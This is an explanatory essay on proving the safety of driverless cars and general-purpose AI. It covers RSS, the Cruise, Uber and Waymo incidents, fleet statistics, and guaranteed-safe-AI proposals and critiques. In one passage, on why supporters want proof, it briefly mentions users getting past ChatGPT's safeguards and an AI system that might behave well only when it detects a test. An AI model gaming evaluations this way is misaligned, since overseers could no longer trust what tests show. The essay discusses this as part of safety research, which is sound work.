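Because the bounds determine how much risk other people bear, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them. So far there is a standard, IEEE 2846, which a working group of the engineers' association IEEE published in 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, can reasonably be expected to move in an initial set of driving scenarios. The aim is to make driverless cars safe without restricting them unnecessarily.

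The standard specifies which assumptions developers have to consider but lets them choose the values. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values for a given scenario and check them afterwards. IEEE warns on the working group's page that following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

The group's June 2022 status report (IEEE, 2022) lists a departing chair from Intel, which then owned Mobileye, an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber. These companies probably know more than anyone about how road users behave. They also gain from low bounds, because a car that assumes the car ahead will brake more gently can follow it more closely. The designers of the wheeled robot gained similarly from assuming slow pedestrians.

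*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection. RSS has equations for the cars' motion, but its rules were not written in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences or check them for contradictions. The paper provides a logic of obligation and permission for doing this. The KeYmaera X proof resolves the objection for cars in a line, the easiest part of RSS.

Perception is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes the gap is known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car can have two independent sensing systems. Suppose each makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, both systems fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers can check the rate of one in 30,000 with recorded data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this takes around 100,000 hours of it. But glare or heavy snow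 can affect both systems at once, and then the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, cites later work that extends RSS to uncertain perception and compares its numbers with recordings of real drivers.

Some readers will also find it odd to define safety by blame, since a passenger with a broken leg doesn't much care that the other driver caused the crash. The fifth rule partly addresses this objection by requiring the car to avoid, if it can, crashes that would have been someone else's fault. This rule is harder to turn into a theorem than a following distance, because whether a car could have avoided a crash depends on everything around it. In San Francisco in 2023, a car failed to avoid a crash of this kind.

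### A pedestrian under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in the city. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, with nobody inside, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the lights changed, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together this timeline from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

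| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The car predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. The car is moving at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
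| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 ft ahead of it. The car is moving at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 ft further on |

She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

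Nearly five seconds before the impact, the car's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that might meet. It did not respond because it did not account for collisions between two other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the software kept losing track of her. The car eventually braked because it detected an object in the road ahead, and the software treats such objects as possible people.

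Exponent concluded that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. A simple calculation supports this, but only if the car reacted within 0.28 s. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), braking at 8 m/s², it needed 4.2 m to stop, and she was 6.6 m away. If it had taken half a second to respond, as in the following-distance example, it would still have hit her, but at about 12 mph.

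The car's response after the impact did more to end Cruise's service. The collision detector classified the impact as a blow to the side of the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites Exponent's finding that the car misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and its own location. As a result, it began pulling over out of traffic instead of staying put.

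This manoeuvre was the car's fallback. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be low-risk. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software misclassified as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 ft.

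A proof that the car is never knowingly unsafe, in Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster's sense, could have held throughout, because the car had no belief that anyone was underneath it. The following-distance theorem does not help either, because it applies only until a collision begins.

The first of the crash's two failures was that the software did not account for one road user knocking another into the car's path. Cruise employees later told the investigators that expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". If nobody had considered the possibility before the crash, it was an unknown unknown, and the best example of one among these cases. But it could have been foreseen, because cars hit pedestrians in every large city and can knock them into the path of another car. Koopman adds that the car could have treated several earlier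 events as warnings, such as a person stranded in live traffic, and that some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

Cruise mishandled a known unknown in the decision to pull over. The detector was meant to distinguish kinds of collision, so its designers must have expected it to be wrong sometimes, and they knew that the sensors had blind spots close to the car. They still let one uncertain answer decide whether the car should move. With Miao and colleagues' correction for cameras, the car would have acted on the worst case consistent with the evidence, which here was a person under the wheels. Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the defect notice, which mentions pedestrians low on the ground in the car's path.

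Regulators learned about the dragging late. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. In those briefings, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole event, often over a bad connection, but did not point out the dragging. The investigators blamed poor leadership and found no proof of deliberate deceit. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Engineers can add a missing variable only after somebody tells them about it, so the safety method has to include open reporting of accidents.

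### Jaywalking in Tempe

Five years earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a modified Volvo that struck her as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk on the evening of 18 March 2018. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected her 5.6 s before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and so never predicted her path. It identified the emergency with 1.2 s left, too late to brake. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the police, the person hired to supervise the car was watching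 a television show. Jaywalking was missing from the model, like the falling crate, but it cannot count as an unknown unknown because everyone who has driven through a town has seen it. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the board blamed the company's safety culture, which seems a fair explanation for leaving out a known hazard.

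### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

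If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive a minute, and the queue at first grows by 60 a minute. The waiting cars block the road, even though each one is behaving as designed and is safe where it stands.

City officials told a hearing that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. A Waymo representative told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

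Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, one cause was the design. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats every car as independent.

In assume-guarantee terms, each car's operation depended on the assumption that help would come quickly, and one power cut made that assumption false for hundreds of cars at once. The time a remote worker takes to answer was a known unknown. Waymo says that it designed the confirmation requests for its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts, so it had in effect a range for the delay, but one that was too narrow. It seems not to have foreseen that its own growth would push the delay outside that range. The remedy was to add a variable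 for whether there is a regional power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) describes how the company can now tell the whole fleet about such a power cut, so the cars no longer need to ask for confirmation at each dark traffic light.

A known hazard can remain unfixed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some Waymo cars had driven past ramp closure signs. After that recall, three more cars entered closed lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt, but California banned the company from its freeways on 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because of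 closed lanes and partly because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the scheme of ISO 21448, roadworks had moved from the unknown hazards to the known ones months before, but they were still hazardous.

### What a clean record shows

A better proof of the following distance could not have prevented any of these events. But developers can estimate how often such events happen by counting them, without knowing what the next one will be.

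Suppose a car has a failure with probability r on each mile, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). If the true rate were high, a clean record would be unlikely. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. Before the crash in October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, according to the report Cruise filed. From that record, one can conclude only that they injured pedestrians at a rate below about 0.6 per million miles. Human drivers injure pedestrians at about 0.34 per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, judging by Waymo's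 published comparison, so Cruise's record was compatible with nearly twice the human rate.

Deaths are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, twelve and a half years.

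Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used a similar argument to justify RSS. They estimate that it would take 30 million miles of driving to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. That is too low even on their own assumptions, because a car with the fatal crash rate they assume for human drivers would have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Their goal was a car a thousand times safer, which they calculated would take 30 billion miles. They also point out that any change to the driving software could introduce a new fault, so the count should strictly start again after each change.

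### Waymo's 271 million miles

The distance that looked out of reach in 2016 is now nearly there. Waymo's safety page counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with those of average human drivers on similar streets, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
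| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo had three of the worst crashes, and the 95 per cent upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, or about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

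The breakdown by crash type is consistent with RSS. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. A car that keeps a safe distance doesn't hit the car in front, but it can't stop another car from hitting it from behind. Since the page includes crashes regardless of fault, many of the remaining 88 probably happened that way.

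Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires it to send to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The human figures involve some guesswork because drivers don't report every crash. The comparison covers only crashes on surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents of November and any case where a car blocks a fire engine without touching it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

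Deaths are still an open question. Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries, and 271 million miles is just short of what Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. The miles also come from many versions of the software. This record is much stronger evidence about injuries than any proof described so far, but it covers too few miles to establish the rate of events that happen once in several hundred million miles.

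### Ten kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Philip Koopman has long argued that such events may determine how safe driverless cars can become. Developers drive a car until it encounters something unexpected, fix the problem and drive on. In a 2018 talk on what he called the "heavy tail safety ceiling", Koopman said that whether this works depends on how the unexpected events are distributed.

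In each of two imaginary cities, a car meets an average of one surprise per 100,000 miles. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring about once in a million miles. After three million miles of testing, the chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so developers who fix everything they have seen remove about 95 per cent of the danger. The second city has 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once in ten billion miles. Three million miles of testing there produce about 30 surprises, as in the first city, but nearly all are of different kinds, and fixing them all removes about 0.03 per cent of the danger.

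A method from wartime codebreaking can tell the two apart. Alan Turing devised it, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has logged 200 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of the 200 are of a kind that occurs only once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is:

30/200 = 15%

To see why, we can remove each logged surprise in turn and check whether the other 199 would have prepared the company for it. They would have for 170 of the surprises, because the same kind occurs elsewhere in the log, but not for the 30 singletons. If the next surprise comes from the same source, it should be of a new kind about as often. After three million miles, the estimate would be around 5 per cent in the first imaginary city and close to 100 per cent in the second.

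If the 200 surprises came from ten million miles of driving, the cars meet one every 50,000 miles and a new kind about every 330,000 miles. No proof can supply this measured rate for events nobody has listed. But the rate depends on how people define a kind. A company that files "person in the road" as one kind will get a lower figure than one that separates children, jaywalkers and people whom another car has knocked over. The log also omits any surprise the car doesn't notice. The rate doesn't measure harm, since a new kind may be a strange hat or a collapsing bridge. And it applies only to the conditions in which the company collected the log, so Waymo could not have used a log from city streets to predict what would happen on freeways.

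### Adding a proof to the miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure of 275 million miles on the assumption that nothing is known about the car beforehand. A proof is a reason to expect fewer crashes, and Bayesian statistics can take it into account by starting with a degree of belief and revising it as evidence comes in. Rushby's formula for surviving n occasions of use already had this structure, since it includes a probability that the system has no faults. No one would believe that a car on public roads will never crash, so safety researchers such as Lorenzo Strigini's group in London use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires a weaker initial belief.

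Suppose an assessor has studied the proofs and tests and is 90 per cent confident that the car's rate of fatal crashes is no more than a tenth of the human rate. To be cautious, the assessor puts the other 10 per cent on the least favourable alternative, a car only just worse than a human driver, whose faults a clean record would take longest to expose. The fleet then drives 76 million miles without a death. A car at a tenth of the human rate has a 92 per cent chance of doing so, and a car at the human rate has a 44 per cent chance. The new confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

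(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 95%

The assessor's prior belief therefore cuts the miles needed from 275 million to 76 million. If the assessor had started at 50 per cent confidence, the fleet would have needed about 300 million, slightly more than with no prior belief, because the method makes very cautious assumptions about the other 50 per cent.

The result therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the starting figure of 90 per cent. As in Rushby's formula, doubt about what the model leaves out limits how far a proof can raise that figure. If an assessor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an omission like those behind the Cruise crash makes the car as dangerous as a human driver, the starting figure can't be higher than 80 per cent, however many theorems the company proves.

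A proof can also help by letting engineers count violations of its assumptions instead of crashes. If the theorem is right, a car that follows the rule can hit the car ahead only when an assumption is false, for instance because the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s² or the sensors misjudge the gap. Such crashes therefore can't happen more often than the assumptions fail. Braking that hard is much more common than fatal crashes, and a runtime monitor can record it on every trip. Three million miles without a case would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less than once per million miles. Misjudged gaps are harder to count because the car's log relies on the same sensors that misjudged them.

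## Proposals for proofs about general-purpose AI

A driverless car only has to drive, so its developers can at least try to list what matters on a road. A general-purpose AI system may write software for one user and explain virology to another, and its effects depend on what people do with its answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should still have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop the Reluplex solver.

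Such a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. "World model" is another term for an environment model, but this one has to cover much more than the depot robot's did. A requirement such as "the program returns a sorted list" concerns only the output, whereas "nobody comes to harm" also concerns everything that happens afterwards.

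### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| World model (0 to 5) | Safety specification (0 to 7) | Verifier (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: rules in ordinary language, which another AI interprets | 2: a standard set of tests |
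| 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states |
| 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | 8: a search that can state how much it has left unchecked |
| 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: a proven limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

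The generator that replaced TaxiNet's camera was a Level 1 world model. The memory safety of the HACMS quadcopter's software came close to Level 5, because it held for any message from anyone. One system can mix levels by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, which is how a model checker treats an unpredictable pedestrian.

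They want verifiers at Level 8 or above. Level 9, a limit backed by a proof of any length, is enough when the guarantee is a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that nobody could read.

The specification is harder to raise to a high level. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, much as Michael Fisher's group did for its agents. But those agents stored their beliefs in a list, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

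### A DNA order from start to finish

One of their examples is a laboratory that makes DNA to order. Customers need the DNA for medicines and research, but somebody might order part of a dangerous virus. The specification is to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens or poisons and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. For each order, an AI system has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

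A narrow version needs almost no biology. Suppose the laboratory has a list of dangerous genomes and the rule is:

The machine makes an order only if the order shares no stretch of 50 letters with any listed genome.

This rule is about strings of letters, and engineers could prove that the machine's software follows it, as the HACMS team did for rules about messages. But even with the theorem still true, a customer could order pieces of 40 letters and join them at home, or order a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

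The broad version limits the probability of harm itself, which is what people want. It would cover both tricks, but only if the world model includes people who join fragments and the model can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. Nobody has such a model. The narrow version gives a strong guarantee, but of something that is only close to what people want.

### If the world model is wrong

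Dalrymple and colleagues expect any world model to contain errors, and propose several ways to limit the harm from those errors, including using many models at once. Suppose three models of biology put the risk from an order at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100, and are weighted 90, 9 and 1 per cent based on the evidence. The weighted average is about one in 9,000. If the laboratory's limit is one in 1,000, it accepts the order.

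If nobody can defend those weights, the laboratory should use the worst case, one in 100, and reject the order. Economists call uncertainty without defensible probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The proposal requires world models to represent both Knightian uncertainty and uncertainty with defensible probabilities. Both are known unknowns. If all three models leave out the same way of causing harm, neither the average nor the worst case accounts for it.

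The chance that the model is wrong can also go into the guarantee. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets it in the real world with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this is 99 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But the formula requires a value for ε, and modellers can't calculate how likely they are to have forgotten something. They could estimate this probability from past surprises, as with the Good–Turing method, but only for conditions like those in which they recorded the surprises.

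The last protection is a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands over control to a trusted backup. For a car, the backup would have a smaller specification and rely on weaker assumptions. The DNA laboratory has an easier fallback, because it can refuse to make anything. But monitoring is harder for the laboratory than for the car, because the harm might appear in another country months after the machine has finished.

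### Why supporters want proof

Supporters argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test. They cite bridges as a precedent for using theory, because about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood them better.

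In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could let a powerful AI design software or plan an action, and accept the result only if it came with a proof of safety. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build proof checking into hardware. A graphics processor would run a program only if it came with a valid proof, and a drone or DNA machine would need a proof for each action. An attack with an engineered virus would then fail at several points, because the design software, the DNA machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would all require proofs. Most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover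 useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success of this kind. His team trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He argued that it should be illegal to deploy artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell a drug without them. The addition example shows that it is possible to get from a trained network to a proof, but "safe for humans" lacks the exact, universally accepted definition that addition has.

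Some of the benefits don't depend on perfect proofs. Regulators and the public could read a specification and object to it, which they can't do with a company's private tests. Rival countries could also check each other's proofs without trusting each other, which Dalrymple and colleagues compare to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible.

### What ARIA has funded

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024, when its £59m programme, Safeguarded AI, began under Dalrymple. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA first planned to develop a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system's output through only with a mathematical guarantee, and set aside £18m for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. An earlier version of the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists energy networks, clinical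 trials and telecommunications as possible uses.

ARIA has since abandoned most of that plan. In late 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the competition for the £18m shortly before applications closed. He said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools and then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA said that round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service, but that companies had since made high-risk models openly available.

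In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's new aims in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The model for this is HACMS, which Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, first ran. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

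The programme's results so far are mainly theory and early tools. Its mathematicians are working on a common language for models that combine software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of this work as finished and some as active. Other teams are building a system in which many AI agents can write and check proofs in parallel. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled how those chains work, and is now developing tools with industrial partners.

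Ammann also wants the tools to handle neural certificates, which are easier to check than to find. An example is a quantity that falls at every step until a power grid returns to its stable state. An AI system can search for such a quantity and train a neural network to represent it, and a small trusted program then checks that it falls. Winikoff's proof about a rubbish-collecting robot used a simple, hand-written quantity of this kind, a measure of the remaining work.

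ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the programme now starts with a firewall, where the world model is smallest, because a firewall deals with messages and engineers can describe every possible message exactly. Ammann plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Until then, the programme can't settle whether anyone can model the physical world well enough for the proposal's more ambitious uses.

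### Can anyone model the harm?

Critics doubt it, and the DNA example shows why. To know whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous, a verifier would have to predict what it does in a human body over months or years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and they are more complicated. The verifier would also need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

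Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his comments on their paper, makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks it can't replace other work on AI safety.

Social harms may be harder still. A genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody attaches it to the wrong event, so a chatbot's developers can't define misinformation by the chatbot's output alone. They would also have to model who might see the output and where. More computing power wouldn't help much, because people disagree about what counts as misleading.

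One reply is that a model doesn't have to be complete. The laboratory could reject everything that isn't clearly safe and make only sequences close to ones with a long record of harmless use. It would then not have to simulate a body, but it would turn away many useful orders. This rule assumes that sequences close to harmless ones are also harmless, yet a small change to a harmless virus can make it dangerous. Biologists can at least test that assumption, which takes the place of an enormous model.

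Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the AI systems people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. If such systems are possible, they argue, then so are sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while the verifier needs one that covers every plan. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a neural network, as a Level 1 model that nobody can audit.

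Critics also observe that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, and ask why more powerful machines should be different. When NASA's engineers used exhaustive checks on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, the guarantee covered the computer's design, not the landing. That is a fair warning, but proofs about physical systems are possible. The ACAS X theorem is about how aircraft move, and it is useful because its assumptions about those movements are explicit.

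### A proof inherits the model's gaps

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. Meeting this condition would eliminate unknown unknowns, but nobody can check whether a model meets it, because there is no complete list of effects to compare the model with.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". This is probably the least serious of the problems. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that today's theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They add that physics alone can't establish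 whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on what human cells are like.

More ordinary omissions are a greater danger. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of computer chips that the proofs left out. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, including its ability to detect tampering and erase its secret keys. This closes a known gap, but the new proof relies on its own model of the chip, which may also leave something out.

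Other people's systems leave an even larger gap in what a proof can cover. Suppose a company proves that its AI agent's software has no security holes. The agent may still send a normal-looking request that triggers an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database and destroys the data. To rule this out, the company would need an exact description of every system the agent might contact. It could forbid the agent to contact other systems, but then the agent would be useless for most work.

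A buyer also has to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see whether the company runs the verified version. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and hopes that cryptography and secure hardware will help. Without a solution, rival countries could check each other's proofs and still not know what the other side was running.

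Dalrymple and colleagues answer the whole objection by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and that a world model at least has them in writing. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, and it also applies to testers who assume, without saying so, that tomorrow's users will resemble today's. The argument is weaker for things nobody thought of, because they are missing from the written model too. A test of the real system can reveal such an omission by accident, as random tests did with the CompCert compiler. Dalrymple and colleagues also want tests and proofs used together.

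### Safety "modulo assumptions"

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim made the more modest claim that proofs could help make self-driving cars safe, leaving aside whether they could make AI safe in general. His design begins with a verified operating-system kernel like seL4. On top of it, a simple verified program limits the neural network that drives the car to actions permitted by the safe-distance rule and the other rules of RSS. Engineers then estimate how often the sensors fail, as they already do for other hardware. The result is a limit on how often the car causes a crash, but it may still be in crashes that it didn't cause.

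The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that this was standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards. But to act cautiously, a car has to detect when it can't interpret what its sensors pick up, and he thinks nobody can guarantee it will do so for things unlike its training data. He also mentioned that toddlers, deer and people on new kinds of vehicle move unpredictably. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

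Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and added the phrase to his title. He also accepted the general point about open worlds, but maintained that his narrower goal was still achievable. He thought it would be a mistake to delay proving that software has no technical flaws until someone can also prove that its users will never be tricked.

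Another commenter objected to Manheim's claim that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He said that a road might be more slippery than the car had estimated, or that the software might misread the road layout even with perfect sensor data. He also complained that the rules ignored pedestrians. Other readers pointed out that the rules do mention them, but he answered that the theorem assumes pedestrians follow rules too, and that real ones often don't.

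Manheim then limited his claim to crashes that the car causes, and excluded pedestrians who jump out away from a crosswalk, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. The critic was right about the original sentence, and the revision is more useful because it lists its exceptions. But a few people came up with those exceptions in discussion over a short time, and there is no reason to think they found them all. For example, the case of the woman whom another car knocked into the path of the Cruise robotaxi fits none of them neatly.

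Manheim and Dietterich agree that a proof about a car depends on its assumptions and that reducing those assumptions is worthwhile. They differ mainly over whether "provably safe" is a fair name for the result. For a general-purpose system, the disagreement is substantive, because the list of assumptions might be too long for anyone to read or check.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They called the last two the really hard ones and hoped AI would take them over. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help. AI has since largely taken over the last two steps, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show.

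Proof-writing has advanced far enough that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had to read all those lines, which removes one of the main practical objections to very large safety proofs.

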